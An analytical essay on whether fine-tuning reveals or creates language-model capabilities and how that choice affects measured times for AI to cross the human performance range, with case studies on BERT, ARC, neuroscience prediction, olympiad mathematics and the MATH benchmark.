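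Dragoi and colleagues therefore propose setting a minimum success rate. Their measure, Cover@τ, is the share of problems that a model solves on at least a fraction τ of its tries. If G(τ) is that share, then

pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) G(τ) dτ,

so pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds. The average threshold, with these weights, is 1/(k + 1). At k = 256 that is about 0.4%, which means that pass@256 mostly measures whether a model succeeds at all and hardly registers how often.

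Reinforcement learning looks much more impressive under stricter thresholds for counting a problem as solved. On five kinds of OMEGA problem that differed from the training problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 14.9% of the problems at least a fifth of the time, but only 1.1% at least four fifths of the time. After training with the most successful method, those figures rose to 33.6% and 23.3%.

Harding and Sharadin's definition also requires reliable success, so a model that solves a problem once in 1,000 tries lacks the ability, unless it usually fails because it isn't trying. When Zhang and colleagues forced the base model to begin every answer with "Alright", as the trained model does, its score with one try rose from 10.0% to 13.2%, about a third of the gain from training. A single word can't have taught the model any mathematics, so some of its failures do seem to come from not trying.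 But most of the gain from training depended on choices later in the answer. Forcing the base model to write "Wait" at fixed kinds of places, to imitate how the trained model checks itself, made it perform much worse, so knowing when to stop and check looks more like a skill than a willingness to try.

The objection is much weaker when a computer can check the answers. Software can run a program against its tests or verify each step of a formal proof, then discard the failures. With a good checker, a model that succeeds once in 10,000 tries is slow but usable for anyone who can pay for tens of thousands of tries. The same model may be useless for medical diagnosis, where nobody can easily tell which of its answers is right.

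## Small task-specific fine-tunes that passed human baselines

Many early reports of AI beating people at a language task involved models fine-tuned for one test. Minerva trained on a broad body of mathematical text, but these models trained on thousands of questions from the same source as the test questions. For such a model, it's uncertain whether the test measured the ability at all, as well as whether fine-tuning revealed or created it.

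### BERT on reading comprehension

In 2018 Google released BERT, a language model with up to 340 million parameters. Its developers trained it to fill in missing words in books and Wikipedia articles totaling 3.3 billion words. In the paper *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) fine-tuned a separate copy of the model for each of 11 language tasks.

One of these was SQuAD 1.1, a collection of about 100,000 questions on Wikipedia passages. The answer is always a run of words in the passage, and the system has to mark where it starts and ends. BERT has no score from before fine-tuning because the untuned model has no output for marking positions. Fine-tuning added 2,048 weights for this and adjusted all the existing ones, which took about half an hour on a single Cloud TPU, Google's hardware for training networks. If a question and its passage come to about 200 tokens, three passes through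 the data total 60 million tokens, under 2% of even one pass through the pretraining text.

F1, in the table below, gives partial credit for answers that overlap with the reference answer.

| SQuAD 1.1 | Exact matches | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human baseline | 82.3% | 91.2% |
| Best earlier system, several models combined | 86.0% | 91.7% |
| One BERT model | 85.1% | 91.8% |
| Seven BERT models combined | 87.4% | 93.2% |

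BERT clearly passed the human baseline, though an earlier system had already done so narrowly. But the baseline is weak, as Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) explain in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* The SQuAD researchers collected at least three answers to each question from online workers, treated one as the human's answer and scored it against the others. They paid $9 an hour and advised workers to finish five questions in two minutes. A worker who selected "in 1998" when the others selected "1998" would not get an exact match. So the human exact-match score of 82.3% partly measures how often hurried workers agree about where an answer begins and ends, and BERT was trained on tens of thousands of examples of such workers' choices.

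A second version of the test, SQuAD 2.0, added questions that the passage doesn't answer. BERT scored 83.1% F1 on it, compared with 89.5% for people. Later fine-tuned systems passed the human baseline on that version too.

### GLUE and SuperGLUE

GLUE is a set of nine tests of sentence understanding, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. In *Human vs. Muppet*, Nangia and Bowman (2019) measured a human baseline of 87.1. They gave online workers short instructions and 20 practice examples per test, then took the majority vote of five workers on up to 500 questions. By July 2019 a fine-tuned model called XLNet had scored 88.4.

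The workers had learned each test from 20 examples, while BERT had learned some of them from hundreds of thousands. Nangia and Bowman therefore fine-tuned BERT again on less data. MNLI, in the table, is the largest inference test, and the Quora test involves judging whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing.

| | Examples per test | GLUE average | MNLI accuracy | Quora F1 |
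| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human workers | 20 | 87.1 | 92.0% | 59.5% |
| BERT | Up to 500 | 68.5 | 61.8% | 51.2% |
| BERT | Up to 1,000 | 70.7 | 66.5% | 55.8% |
| BERT | Up to 5,000 | 75.8 | 76.4% | 61.0% |
| BERT | All (up to 393,000) | 80.5 | 86.7% | 72.1% |

BERT's results on MNLI suggest that fine-tuning did more than reveal what the model could already do. BERT gained 25 points when the training set grew from 500 examples to the full 393,000. MNLI has three possible answers, so 500 labels carry at most about 800 bits, while the full set carries at most about 620,000. But on a test built from Wikipedia text, BERT reached 85.7% with 500 examples and only 92.7% with all 108,000. BERT had read Wikipedia in pretraining, so it may already have learned most of what it needed for that test.

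A model can also beat people by learning how a dataset was labeled, which apparently accounts for much of BERT's lead on the Quora test. Nangia and Bowman found it hard to write instructions that would teach the human workers to match those labels. When they counted only the questions on which all five workers agreed, BERT's lead shrank from 12.6 points to 3.9.

SuperGLUE is a harder successor to GLUE, with a human baseline of 89.8. *SuperGLUE* (2019) reported that fine-tuned versions of BERT trailed people by nearly 20 points. In 2020, GPT-3 scored 71.8 with 32 solved examples of each task in its prompt and no fine-tuning, roughly matching fine-tuned BERT, a model about 500 times smaller. Fine-tuned models larger than BERT first passed the human baseline in January 2021. Even ChatGPT, without examples in its prompt, scored below people on all five SuperGLUE tasks for which Declerck and colleagues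 list its results. It got 64.6% on judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, compared with 80.0% for people and 77.7% for the best fine-tuned system.

SuperGLUE's human baselines have problems. For six of its ten tasks, they rest on only 100 questions. Workers on another task earned an average of $3.60 an hour. Some answers in the key are also wrong. According to one passage, shower gel is a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, but the key answers "true" to the question of whether washing your hair with shower gel is bad. A fine-tuned model can learn the habits of the people who wrote the key, including their bad ones, and so get credit on questions where a careful human reader is marked wrong.

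### Fitted to the test

The most serious objection to these results is that the models often fail when the test changes. HANS, a test by McCoy and colleagues, contains sentence pairs on which simple tricks give the wrong answer. For example, "the judge thanked the lawyer" has the same words as "the lawyer thanked the judge" but doesn't follow from it. According to Declerck and colleagues, BERT's accuracy falls to chance or below on such tests. Other researchers found that models could do surprisingly well on inference tests without seeing the first sentence of each pair, because workers asked to write a contradiction often added a word like "not".

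Reading tests have the same weakness. In 2017 Jia and Liang added a distracting sentence to SQuAD passages, and the average F1 of 16 models fell from 75% to 36%. Those models predate BERT, so the result is only indirect evidence about BERT. Declerck and colleagues also cite a question-answering model, BART, whose accuracy fell from 76% to under 2% when neither the question nor the answer had appeared in its training data.

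A model that learns that sentence pairs containing "not" are usually contradictions is much like one that has memorised a mathematics test. Its score goes up, but training has neither revealed nor created the ability that the test was meant to measure. "Fitted to the test" is a useful third verdict, but it describes the score, not a third way for a model to get an ability. Researchers have to check for it first, because until they rule it out, a high SQuAD score is weak evidence that BERT could read at a human level, and there may be no such ability to classify as revealed or created.

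Fitting to the tests probably explains only part of BERT's performance. Devlin and colleagues fine-tuned BERT models of different sizes on the same 3,600 examples of a paraphrase task, and accuracy rose from 79.8% for the smallest to 87.8% for the largest. Since the examples were the same, the difference must have come from the models and their pretraining. However, larger models may be better at finding shortcuts.

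### Training on one puzzle at a time

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, consists of puzzles made from coloured grids. Each puzzle usually shows two to seven pairs of grids, in which the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so a model can't get far by learning patterns in the answers.

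In *H-ARC*, LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024) gave each of 946 online workers up to five of ARC's 400 public evaluation puzzles. The workers solved an average of 60.2% within two attempts. About a quarter of them left early, so the true average could be anywhere from 52.4% to 65.4%, depending on how they would have done.

Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, used a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned it on a large collection of computer-generated puzzles, after which it solved 18.3% of the evaluation puzzles. They then added a second stage of training, which started afresh for every puzzle:

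1. Hide one of the example pairs and ask the model to predict it from the others. Do this for each pair in turn.
2. Make more practice questions by flipping, rotating and recolouring the grids, up to a limit of 250.
3. Train a new adapter on these questions.
4. Answer the real question in several rotated and flipped versions, turn the answers back and take a vote.
5. Discard the adapter and go on to the next puzzle.

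This raised the score to 47.1%. The whole procedure took about seven minutes per puzzle on one chip.

Akyürek and colleagues describe their best result as matching average human performance, but test-time training didn't achieve that alone. It reached 53.0% with a different fine-tuned model, from a project called BARC. The score passed the human average only when they added a second BARC model that solves puzzles by writing programs. The paper gives that combined score as 61.9% in the text and 62.8% in its table of results. On a hidden set of puzzles, the combined system scored 47.5%. The paper also lists a "best human" score of 97.8%, which is the share of puzzles that at least one worker solved, not any individual's score on the full set.

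By most of the criteria, the second stage is an extreme form of elicitation. It used less than a millionth of Llama 3's pretraining compute, and seven of the largest possible grids hold at most about 21,000 bits. Most importantly, the training data contained nothing new, because the same example pairs were already in the model's prompt. But training on the examples still improved on having them only in the prompt. Some of the gain from 18.3% to 47.1% came from voting, but Akyürek and colleagues also tested training without voting, using BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 27 difficult language tasks. With ten solved examples in its prompt, the model scored 50.5%, and training on those ten examples raised this to 57.8%.

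When a person studies the example grids for seven minutes, we count that time as part of solving the puzzle rather than as instruction that created a new ability. It seems most natural to treat the test-time training the same way. The model and its training routine together could solve 47.1% of the puzzles before seeing any of them. The model alone couldn't, and the earlier fine-tuning on generated puzzles did the most to prepare it. *Product of Experts with LLMs* (2025) describes a similar system whose Llama version needed 15 hours of initial fine-tuning but only 12 seconds per puzzle. That first stage looks more like creation, since it gave the model extensive practice at a kind of task it had barely been able to do.

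*ARC Prize 2024* (2024) called test-time training a dominant approach among entries based on language models and predicted it would remain the main technique for unfamiliar tasks. But Akyürek and colleagues also list a score of 82.8% for o3, a general reasoning model from OpenAI. The original puzzles therefore no longer separate the best models from the average person, and by late 2026 ARC's designers had a harder set, ARC-AGI-2. Researchers still use ARC-style puzzles to study how models learn, as in *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC* (2026). However, *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) argues that accuracy on such puzzles isn't necessarily a good guide to the underlying ability.

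### A case where the label doesn't matter

Sometimes a base model outperforms people before anyone fine-tunes it. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, wrote 200 questions that each show two versions of a recent paper's abstract. The test-taker has to pick the real abstract over one with changed findings, such as swapped roles for two brain regions.

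A group of 171 neuroscientists answered about six questions each and were right 63.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Answers in the top fifth for self-rated expertise on the question's topic were right 66.2% of the time. Fifteen general language models averaged 81.4%, and all of them beat the experts.

Luo and colleagues calculated the probability each model assigned to each of the two versions and counted the more probable one as the model's choice. Because the models didn't have to write an answer, this method avoids the formatting problems that can hide an ability. Base models did slightly better than models tuned for conversation.

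They then trained an adapter for one of the models, Mistral-7B, on 1.3 billion tokens from neuroscience journals. The adapter had 629 million parameters, nearly twice as many as BERT, so this fine-tune was small only compared with pretraining. The adapter raised the model's score by 3 points, or about six of the 200 questions.

Fine-tuning probably both revealed knowledge of neuroscience and added some, since Mistral may have seen some of the papers before but surely not all of them. A small model that Luo and colleagues trained from scratch on neuroscience papers also beat the experts, which shows that such text can create the ability. This distinction doesn't matter for the comparison with people, because Mistral was already far above the experts before fine-tuning added the last 3 points.

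### Two routes to olympiad gold

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) sets six problems worth seven points each and requires full proofs. The human baseline is much higher than in the other cases, because the contestants are already among the best school-age mathematicians in their countries and only about a twelfth of them win gold.

Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, used three commercial models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5, without changing their weights. A model writes a proof, tries to improve it, and then checks it step by step under a separate prompt. It uses the list of errors to correct the proof, and the cycle repeats until the proof passes the check five times. They report that the pipeline solved five of the six problems with each model, which would have been enough for gold that year.

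Without the pipeline, the same models scored between 21.4% and 38.1% of the points, even though each wrote 32 solutions per problem and submitted the one it judged best. Part of the trouble was that Gemini could use at most 32,768 tokens of reasoning at a time, which Huang and Yang say is too few for a typical olympiad problem. The pipeline let it continue where it had stopped.

Huang and Yang published the proofs but don't report official grades. Their first solutions to two of the problems used the hints "use induction" and "use analytic geometry", though the models later solved both without hints, using more computation. The best independent evidence comes from a university competition held after they had released their code. MathArena, a project that tests models on mathematics, ran the pipeline with Gemini and got 94.5%, which would have placed third among 434 contestants. Gemini alone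 got 57.7%, equivalent to 92nd place.

The weights never changed, so the ability was already latent in the models as sold. The sampling criterion can underestimate a model, since 32 separate tries had made these models look far weaker than they were. But all three had already been through extensive post-training, so the result doesn't show that their base models could have done the same.

In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two specialised versions of NVIDIA's 550-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Ultra. They trained one on about 415,000 proofs, corrections and checks generated by DeepSeek-V4-Pro, another company's model. By my calculation, that is up to 35 billion tokens, more than the largest Minerva model was trained on. They trained the other with reinforcement learning on 9,597 problems that Nemotron could already solve in one to three of four attempts.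 They then used the original and both new versions together to write 384 proofs per problem in the first round, and to repeatedly check and revise the best ones.

The system officially entered the 2026 olympiad and scored 30 out of 42, one point above the gold cutoff. It solved four problems completely and got one point on each of the others.

Comparing the two projects directly would be unfair because the models, problems, graders and amounts of computing all differ, and both projects relied on a long search. Comparing Nemotron's three versions with one another is a better way to find out what the training added. Moshkov and colleagues ran each version by itself on 30 other problems, worth 210 points, and a jury of three other companies' models graded the proofs. A proof counts towards the first column only if the system's own check accepted it.

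| Version | Points after one round | Final points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 34 | 162 |
| Trained on DeepSeek's solutions | 70 | 165 |
| Reinforcement learning | 47 | 180 |
| All three together, with more computing | 91 | 188 |

Training on DeepSeek's solutions doubled the score after one round, but the trained model's lead over the original had almost disappeared by the end. The original could get most of the same improvement by searching for longer, so this looks like elicitation. Reinforcement learning left a larger final lead of 18 points, even though it used only problems the model could already sometimes solve.

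There is also some evidence that fine-tuning created a capability. In a separate comparison of first-round proofs, the version trained on DeepSeek's solutions produced accepted proofs for five problems that the reinforcement-learning version had missed. Doubling the reinforcement-learning version's attempts from 128 to 256 recovered only one of the five. Training on DeepSeek's solutions therefore extended what the system could prove in one round, though a longer search might have found the other four proofs.

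Nobody has reported how the original Nemotron would have done alone at the 2026 olympiad. On the practice problems, the original model got 90% as many points as the best single version, but the full system cleared the gold cutoff by only one point. The training may well have raised the result from silver to gold without creating much of the underlying ability.

### Where the criteria disagree

The table applies the five criteria to each case. An entry of "revealed" or "created" is what that criterion suggests by itself, and some entries are judgement calls.

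| Case | Compute fraction | Data novelty | Information added | Generalization | Sampling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT on SQuAD and GLUE | Revealed: under 2% on SQuAD | Mixed: familiar English, new labelling habits | Mostly created: scores kept rising with more labels | Neither: often failed on altered tests | Can't apply: no answers before fine-tuning |
| ARC, training on each puzzle | Revealed: under a millionth | Revealed: the examples were already in the prompt | Revealed: at most about 21,000 bits | Unclear: each adapter served one puzzle | Created at two tries, unknown beyond that |
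| Neuroscience fine-tune | Probably revealed: Mistral's pretraining total isn't public | Mixed: some papers were probably new | Not measured | Unclear: the small gain held on later papers | Uninformative: two options, so guessing soon succeeds |
| Olympiad 2025, weights unchanged | Revealed: no training | Revealed: no new data | Revealed: no bits added to the weights | Revealed: also worked at a university competition | Misleading: 32 tries fell far short |
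| Olympiad 2026, two fine-tunes | Probably revealed: large, but small beside pretraining | Created for DeepSeek's solutions, revealed for reinforcement learning | Not measured | Unclear: the gains held on new problems | Mixed: some problems came within reach only after training |

The compute fraction points to elicitation in every row, so it can't distinguish these cases. Only the generalization criterion reveals the problem with BERT. The criteria conflict most in the ARC row, where a model that fails with the examples in its prompt can succeed after training on those same examples. Whether that counts as a new ability depends on whether the training routine is part of the system being judged.

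## What the answer does to measured crossing speeds

Measuring a crossing time that starts or ends with a fine-tuned model requires deciding whether to date the ability from that model or from its base model.

The question of whether fine-tuning reveals or creates a capability hardly came up with older systems, because developers built each program for one game and there was no earlier general model that might have had the latent ability. Chess programs took 40 to 49 years to cross the human range. AI Impacts (2020) gives over 30 years for English draughts and about 20 for the video game StarCraft, where the upper baseline is a high-level professional. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, estimates that Go programs were better than human beginners by 1987. A program first beat the top-ranked player in 2017, so that crossing took more than 30 years.

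AI crossed the human range much faster in image recognition. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled pictures, and in the usual test a program gets five guesses at what each picture shows. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) puts the crossing from untrained to trained human level at three years. A network called AlexNet passed the untrained level in 2012 with an error rate of 15.3%, and in 2015 another network reached 4.5%, below the 5.1% of a person who had practised the categories. The untrained baseline comes from only five people, who were right between 74% and 89% of the time. AlexNet's accuracy of 84.7% beat their median of 81%, but not the best of them.

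### When fine-tuning changes a crossing time

Suppose that models without fine-tuning pass the low baseline at date L and the high one at date H, and that fine-tuned models pass them a months and b months earlier. The crossing time for fine-tuned models is then

(H − b) − (L − a) = (H − L) + (a − b).

If a and b are equal, fine-tuning doesn't change the crossing time. Say untuned models pass the low baseline in January 2021 and the high one in January 2024, a crossing time of 36 months. If fine-tuning brings both dates forward by a year, the crossing still takes 36 months. If it brings the low date forward by 18 months and the high date by only 6, the crossing takes 48 months, even though the fine-tuned models pass both baselines earlier.

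A record that mixes tuned and untuned models can give a misleading crossing time even when the lifts are equal at both ends. If each lift is one year, the record shows a crossing time of 24 months when it starts with untuned models and ends with tuned ones, and 48 months when the order is reversed.

The lift should be measured here in months of ordinary progress rather than points. Twenty points might equal two years of progress when scores are rising slowly, but only a few months when they are rising fast. Equal gains in points at both ends can therefore still change the crossing time.

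Labeling an ability "revealed" rather than "created" moves its date back to the base model's release. The label therefore matters a lot for a fine-tune of a three-year-old model, but very little for one released a few weeks after its base model.

### MATH from 40% to 90%

The MATH test is an example with real dates. Its human baselines are one student's score of 40% and the two best students' score of 90%.

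Google announced PaLM in April 2022 and Minerva that June. Minerva passed 40% on MATH only with majority voting. OpenAI released GPT-4, a general model, in March 2023. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2023) report in *Solving Challenging Math Word Problems Using GPT-4 Code Interpreter with Code-based Self-Verification* that GPT-4 scored 42.2% on MATH.

At the upper end, Google reported results in May 2024 for a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro specialised in mathematics. According to Wccftech's *Google’s Special Secret A.I. Model Is Likely To Beat You*, it scored 80.6% with one answer per problem and 91.1% when it selected one of 256 solutions it had produced. On 12 September, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported 94.8% for the general model o1, also with one answer per problem. *HARP* (2024) notes that OpenAI's reported scores for its o1 models are for MATH-500, not the full test.

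There are at least three defensible ways to turn these scores into a crossing time:

| Rule, applied at both ends | First past 40% | First past 90% | Crossing time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minerva is a new system, so every fine-tune counts from its own date | Minerva, June 2022 | Mathematical version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, May 2024 | 23 months |
| Minerva is PaLM revealed, so every fine-tune counts from its base model's date | PaLM, April 2022 | Gemini 1.5 Pro, February 2024 | 22 months |
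| Specialised fine-tunes don't count | GPT-4, March 2023 | o1, September 2024 | 18 months |

Whether Minerva's ability was revealed or created changes the measured crossing time by only one month. PaLM came out two months before Minerva, and Gemini 1.5 Pro came out three months before its mathematical version, so using the base models' release dates moves the start and end of the crossing back by similar amounts. If Google built the mathematical version on the updated Gemini 1.5 Pro released in May, the base models' dates give 25 months instead of 22.

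The number of answers per problem matters more than whether specialised models count. With one answer per problem, Minerva scored 33.6% and the mathematical Gemini 80.6%, so neither reached its baseline. Among the models compared here, GPT-4 and o1 then set the two dates with or without the specialised models, and the crossing takes 18 months.

Changing rules halfway distorts the measured crossing speed most. Starting with PaLM and ending with o1 gives 29 months, while starting with GPT-4 and ending with the mathematical Gemini gives 14. Someone could report either figure, with accurate scores, as the time AI took to cross the human range on MATH.

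Another problem with the second rule is that PaLM may not have been the first model that fine-tuning could have taken past 40%. Lewkowycz and colleagues also tested OpenAI's davinci-002, which scored 19.1% without Minerva's training, more than twice PaLM's score. Nobody has reported training older models such as GPT-3 on Minerva's data. The dates in the second row are therefore the latest possible, and the true crossing time under that rule could be longer or shorter.

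Excluding specialised fine-tunes doesn't exclude all specialised training either, because a "general" model can have received such training before release. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) discloses that OpenAI mixed data from the training sets of MATH and GSM8K into GPT-4's training. This data was a tiny fraction of the total, but training on MATH problems did raise the smallest PaLM's score.

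GPT-4's place at the low end is also uncertain. In *GPT-Fathom*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested the March 2023 version themselves and got 38.6%, just under the baseline. By that measurement, the low date becomes that of the next general model to pass 40%, and the crossing time is shorter.

Tools, like fine-tuning, may reveal a capability or create one. By August 2023, a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code scored 69.7% on MATH. It reached 84.3% when Zhou and colleagues told it to check its answers with code and gave more weight to the checked answers in a vote. So a GPT-4 system covered nearly all of the range from 40% to 90% within five months of the model's release. If the tools only revealed what GPT-4 could already do, a single model was capable of covering most of that range.

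### How much the human baselines limit the result

The human baselines are a bigger source of error than the choice between the three rules. With only 20 problems per student, the lower baseline could be anywhere from about 22% to 61%, and the upper one anywhere from about 70% to 97%.

If the baselines are 61% and 70%, the crossing could be almost instantaneous. OpenAI reports scores of 60.3% for GPT-4o, below both baselines, and 85.5% for o1-preview, above both. If the baselines are 22% and 97%, Minerva passes the lower one in June 2022 with a single answer per problem, but even o1 falls short of the upper one more than two years later.

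The upper baseline may also reflect carelessness more than the limits of human ability. Hendrycks and colleagues say that the olympiad gold medallist missed questions only because of small arithmetic errors, and that an expert with enough time could in theory get everything right. It is safest to conclude only that AI went from the level of a weak university student to that of a very strong one in roughly one and a half to two and a half years, since the data aren't precise enough to distinguish 22 months from 23.

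### Predicting when an ability will appear

Comparing the lift at the two ends of a range requires fine-tuning many models of different strengths in the same way. Snell, Wallace and colleagues did this at the very bottom of the range in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024). On some tests, models score no better than guessing until they reach a certain strength and then start to improve, which researchers call emergence.

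Snell and colleagues used saved versions of OpenLLaMA, a family of open models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. They measured a model's strength by its pretraining loss L, the average penalty for its predictions, which falls as the model gets better. They described the scores with the formula

score = A · max(E − L, 0) + B,

where B is the score from guessing, E is the loss at which improvement begins, and A is how quickly scores rise after that. Fine-tuning on a task moved E towards weaker models, and more data moved it further. If D is the number of fine-tuning examples, the shift roughly followed

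E(D) = k · (log D)^α + C,

where k, α and C are constants for the task.

Fine-tuning can help forecast an ability before any untuned model has it. Snell and colleagues fine-tuned the 3-billion-parameter models on different amounts of data and fitted a curve to the results. They then extended the curve down to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt, to predict where untuned models would start to improve. On all four tests, the prediction was close to the larger models' later results.

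How far ahead the method works depends on the test. Training compute for the leading models grew roughly four- to fivefold a year until 2024. Few developers now disclose it, so the current rate is uncertain. The table shows how much warning the method would give at fourfold growth and at a slower rate:

| Test | How far ahead, in pretraining compute | Warning at 4-fold growth a year | Warning at 2.5-fold growth a year |
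| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU | 4.3 times | 13 months | 19 months |
| GSM8K | 3.9 times | 12 months | 18 months |
| CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) | 2.3 times | 7 months | 11 months |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times | 6 months | 8 months |

These conversions are rough. Developers also improve their data and methods, so a given increase in strength arrives sooner than compute alone suggests. The test cases also used small models and benchmarks that the best models of the time had largely mastered. Snell and colleagues tried one harder case, a programming benchmark on which every Llama 2 model scored close to zero. They predicted that a Llama 2 model would start to improve at about 325 billion parameters, but there was no model of that size to check this against.

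The forecast does not explain why fine-tuning has this effect. Fine-tuning might surface abilities that the weaker models already had, in which case those abilities appeared earlier than the untuned scores suggest. Or it might speed up a change that more pretraining would have brought about anyway, in which case fine-tuning created the abilities early. The forecast works equally well either way, so someone who only wants to know when untuned models will start to succeed doesn't need to know which explanation is right.

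### Newer models that have practised for the test

Crossing times usually compare old models with new ones, and developers prepare new models for tests much more thoroughly. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) call this preparation "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. A developer might add instructions with answers to the pretraining data, or choose the mixture of web pages that gives the best test scores. This isn't cheating, because the training data doesn't have to contain any test questions.

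Researchers split 56 base models into two groups, those from before November 2023 and those from after. For the same pretraining compute, the newer models scored 7 percentage points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and about 600,000 math problems for GSM8K. The older models improved far more than the newer ones, and no significant difference between the groups remained.

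Other experiments support the idea that preparation explains the gap. When the researchers fine-tuned only some of the older models, a similar gap appeared between the tuned and untuned ones, and it disappeared after both groups received further training. MMLU questions normally list four options, and the model answers with a letter. When the researchers checked which full answer a model rated most probable, the newer models' lead on MMLU vanished. On two other tests, the newer models led only when the questions used the lettered format. So the newer models were better at multiple-choice tests but didn't necessarily know more.

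In a mixed record like the one in the earlier example, the old models at the low end are untuned and the new models at the high end have in effect already been tuned, which makes the crossing look too fast. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured how much the best score available at each level of compute had improved since November 2023. After they gave all the models the same fine-tuning, that improvement was about a sixth as large.

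The comparison shows that much of the apparent gain in efficiency on these two tests came from preparation. This result doesn't mean that AI progress was six times slower than it looked, because the comparison holds compute fixed. Developers were also using much more compute, which kept improving scores after the adjustment.

Fine-tuning also made sudden jumps look less sudden. Untuned scores on MMLU stayed near guessing for years and then rose sharply, while tuned scores rose fairly steadily. Without fine-tuning, models began to beat guessing at around 10²² FLOP of pretraining compute. After fine-tuning on 64,000 examples, they did so at around 6 × 10²⁰, about 17 times less. If compute grows fourfold a year, that is roughly two years earlier. Pretraining compute also explained 95% of the variation in scores after fine-tuning, up from 63% without it.

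The equal scores after fine-tuning may not mean that the older and newer models were equally able beforehand. In the experiment with children's stories, a model that had never learned to write plot twists caught up with the others after enough training. Fine-tuning on 600,000 mathematics problems could likewise have given older models an ability that newer ones already had, erasing a real difference. It can't have erased every difference, because the models with more pretraining compute still did better afterward. But the GSM8K result fits creation in the older models about as well as it fits elicitation. The MMLU result is stronger evidence of elicitation because changing the question format removed the gap without any training.

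### Giving every model the same practice

In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) turned the adjustment into a general method. For each of 24 tests, they fine-tuned 61 models on the same data and compared the models' rankings before and after.

Kendall's τ measures agreement between two rankings as the share of pairs of models they put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ between two tests' rankings rose from 0.51 before the shared fine-tuning to 0.74 after it. If there are no ties, two tests on average ordered about 76% of pairs the same way before and 87% after. A single underlying factor, which closely tracked pretraining compute, explained 69% of the variation in scores before and 85% after.

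The method would suit crossing times because it treats old and new models alike. But researchers need the old models' weights to apply it, so they can't use it to settle the MATH example. Zhang and colleagues used only models with fewer than 14 billion parameters, and nearly all their tests were multiple-choice. Each test needed at least 1,000 training examples, which many of the hardest tests don't have.

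The 2026 conference version of *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* describes the result as a model's potential and recommends measuring it alongside ordinary scores. Measuring both seems right for crossing times too, because the date when people could first use an ability and the date when a model could first have acquired it with a fixed amount of fine-tuning can be years apart.

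Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, remove the need for a training set. They first use reinforcement learning on one question with a known answer. They then continue on the test's questions without the answers, rewarding the model when its answer matches its own majority vote. This addresses a weakness of the supervised method, under which one model's score on MATH-500 varied by more than 16 points depending on the training data.

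Versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that other researchers had fine-tuned for reasoning originally led the original model by an average of 27 points. Applying the method to both the original and the fine-tuned versions almost eliminated that lead. A version that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions kept its advantage, which fits the earlier evidence that a stronger model's solutions can add something new.

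Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains come from familiarity with the task rather than better reasoning. But the practice they give the base model is itself reinforcement learning on mathematics, much like the training some of the other versions had already received. It may therefore be bringing out latent reasoning or repeating the training under study. Either way, little training is needed to produce the gain, so it would be a mistake to assume that the underlying ability first appeared when the fine-tuned versions were released.

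Their method also changed how models compared with human doctors on a test of medical diagnosis. The models did poorly at first but became about as accurate as the doctors after the practice. From the first results alone, someone could have concluded that AI was still well below the human range.

If models get practice, people arguably should too. In the ImageNet comparison, the median untrained person was wrong 19% of the time, while a person who had practised was wrong 5.1% of the time. Much of the apparent range of human ability on ImageNet may be due to practice.

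Developers have a reason to adopt a shared practice of tuning every model before testing, but perhaps not to adopt it alone. *Leaderboard Incentives* analyses test rankings as a game in which companies can spend resources on raising their scores. Under current rules, the game has no stable outcome. If the organiser tunes every model before testing it, under mild conditions there is exactly one stable outcome, and it ranks the models by their underlying quality. This mathematical result about rankings doesn't show how much tuning would be enough for a real test, or when an ability first appeared.

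### From fast crossings to fast general progress

The argument from particular tests to general progress goes roughly like this:

1. AI has crossed the human range on several tests within a few years.
2. The scores at both ends reflect real ability, under the same rules.
3. Those tests resemble most of the work that people do.
4. Models will be able to make similar gains on other work at a similar pace.
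5. Therefore, AI will cross the human range on most work within a few years.

Premise 1 depends on whether fine-tuning is said to reveal or create a capability when a fine-tune comes long after its base model, or when one training method lifts scores across most of the range. Competitive programming is an example of the second case. GPT-4o, released by OpenAI in May 2024, ranked in the 11th percentile of human competitors on Codeforces. That September, OpenAI reported the 89th percentile for o1 and the 93rd for a version with further training on programming. If o1's training created the ability, AI crossed most of the range in four months. If it revealed the ability, the crossing should be measured from the first model that could have reached the 11th percentile after the same training. That model may be much older than GPT-4o, but nobody seems to have run the comparison.

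For premise 2, whether a model was fitted to the test matters much more than whether its ability was revealed or created. BERT's score on SQuAD partly reflected such fitting, so a short crossing time on a test like SQuAD is weak evidence about reading.

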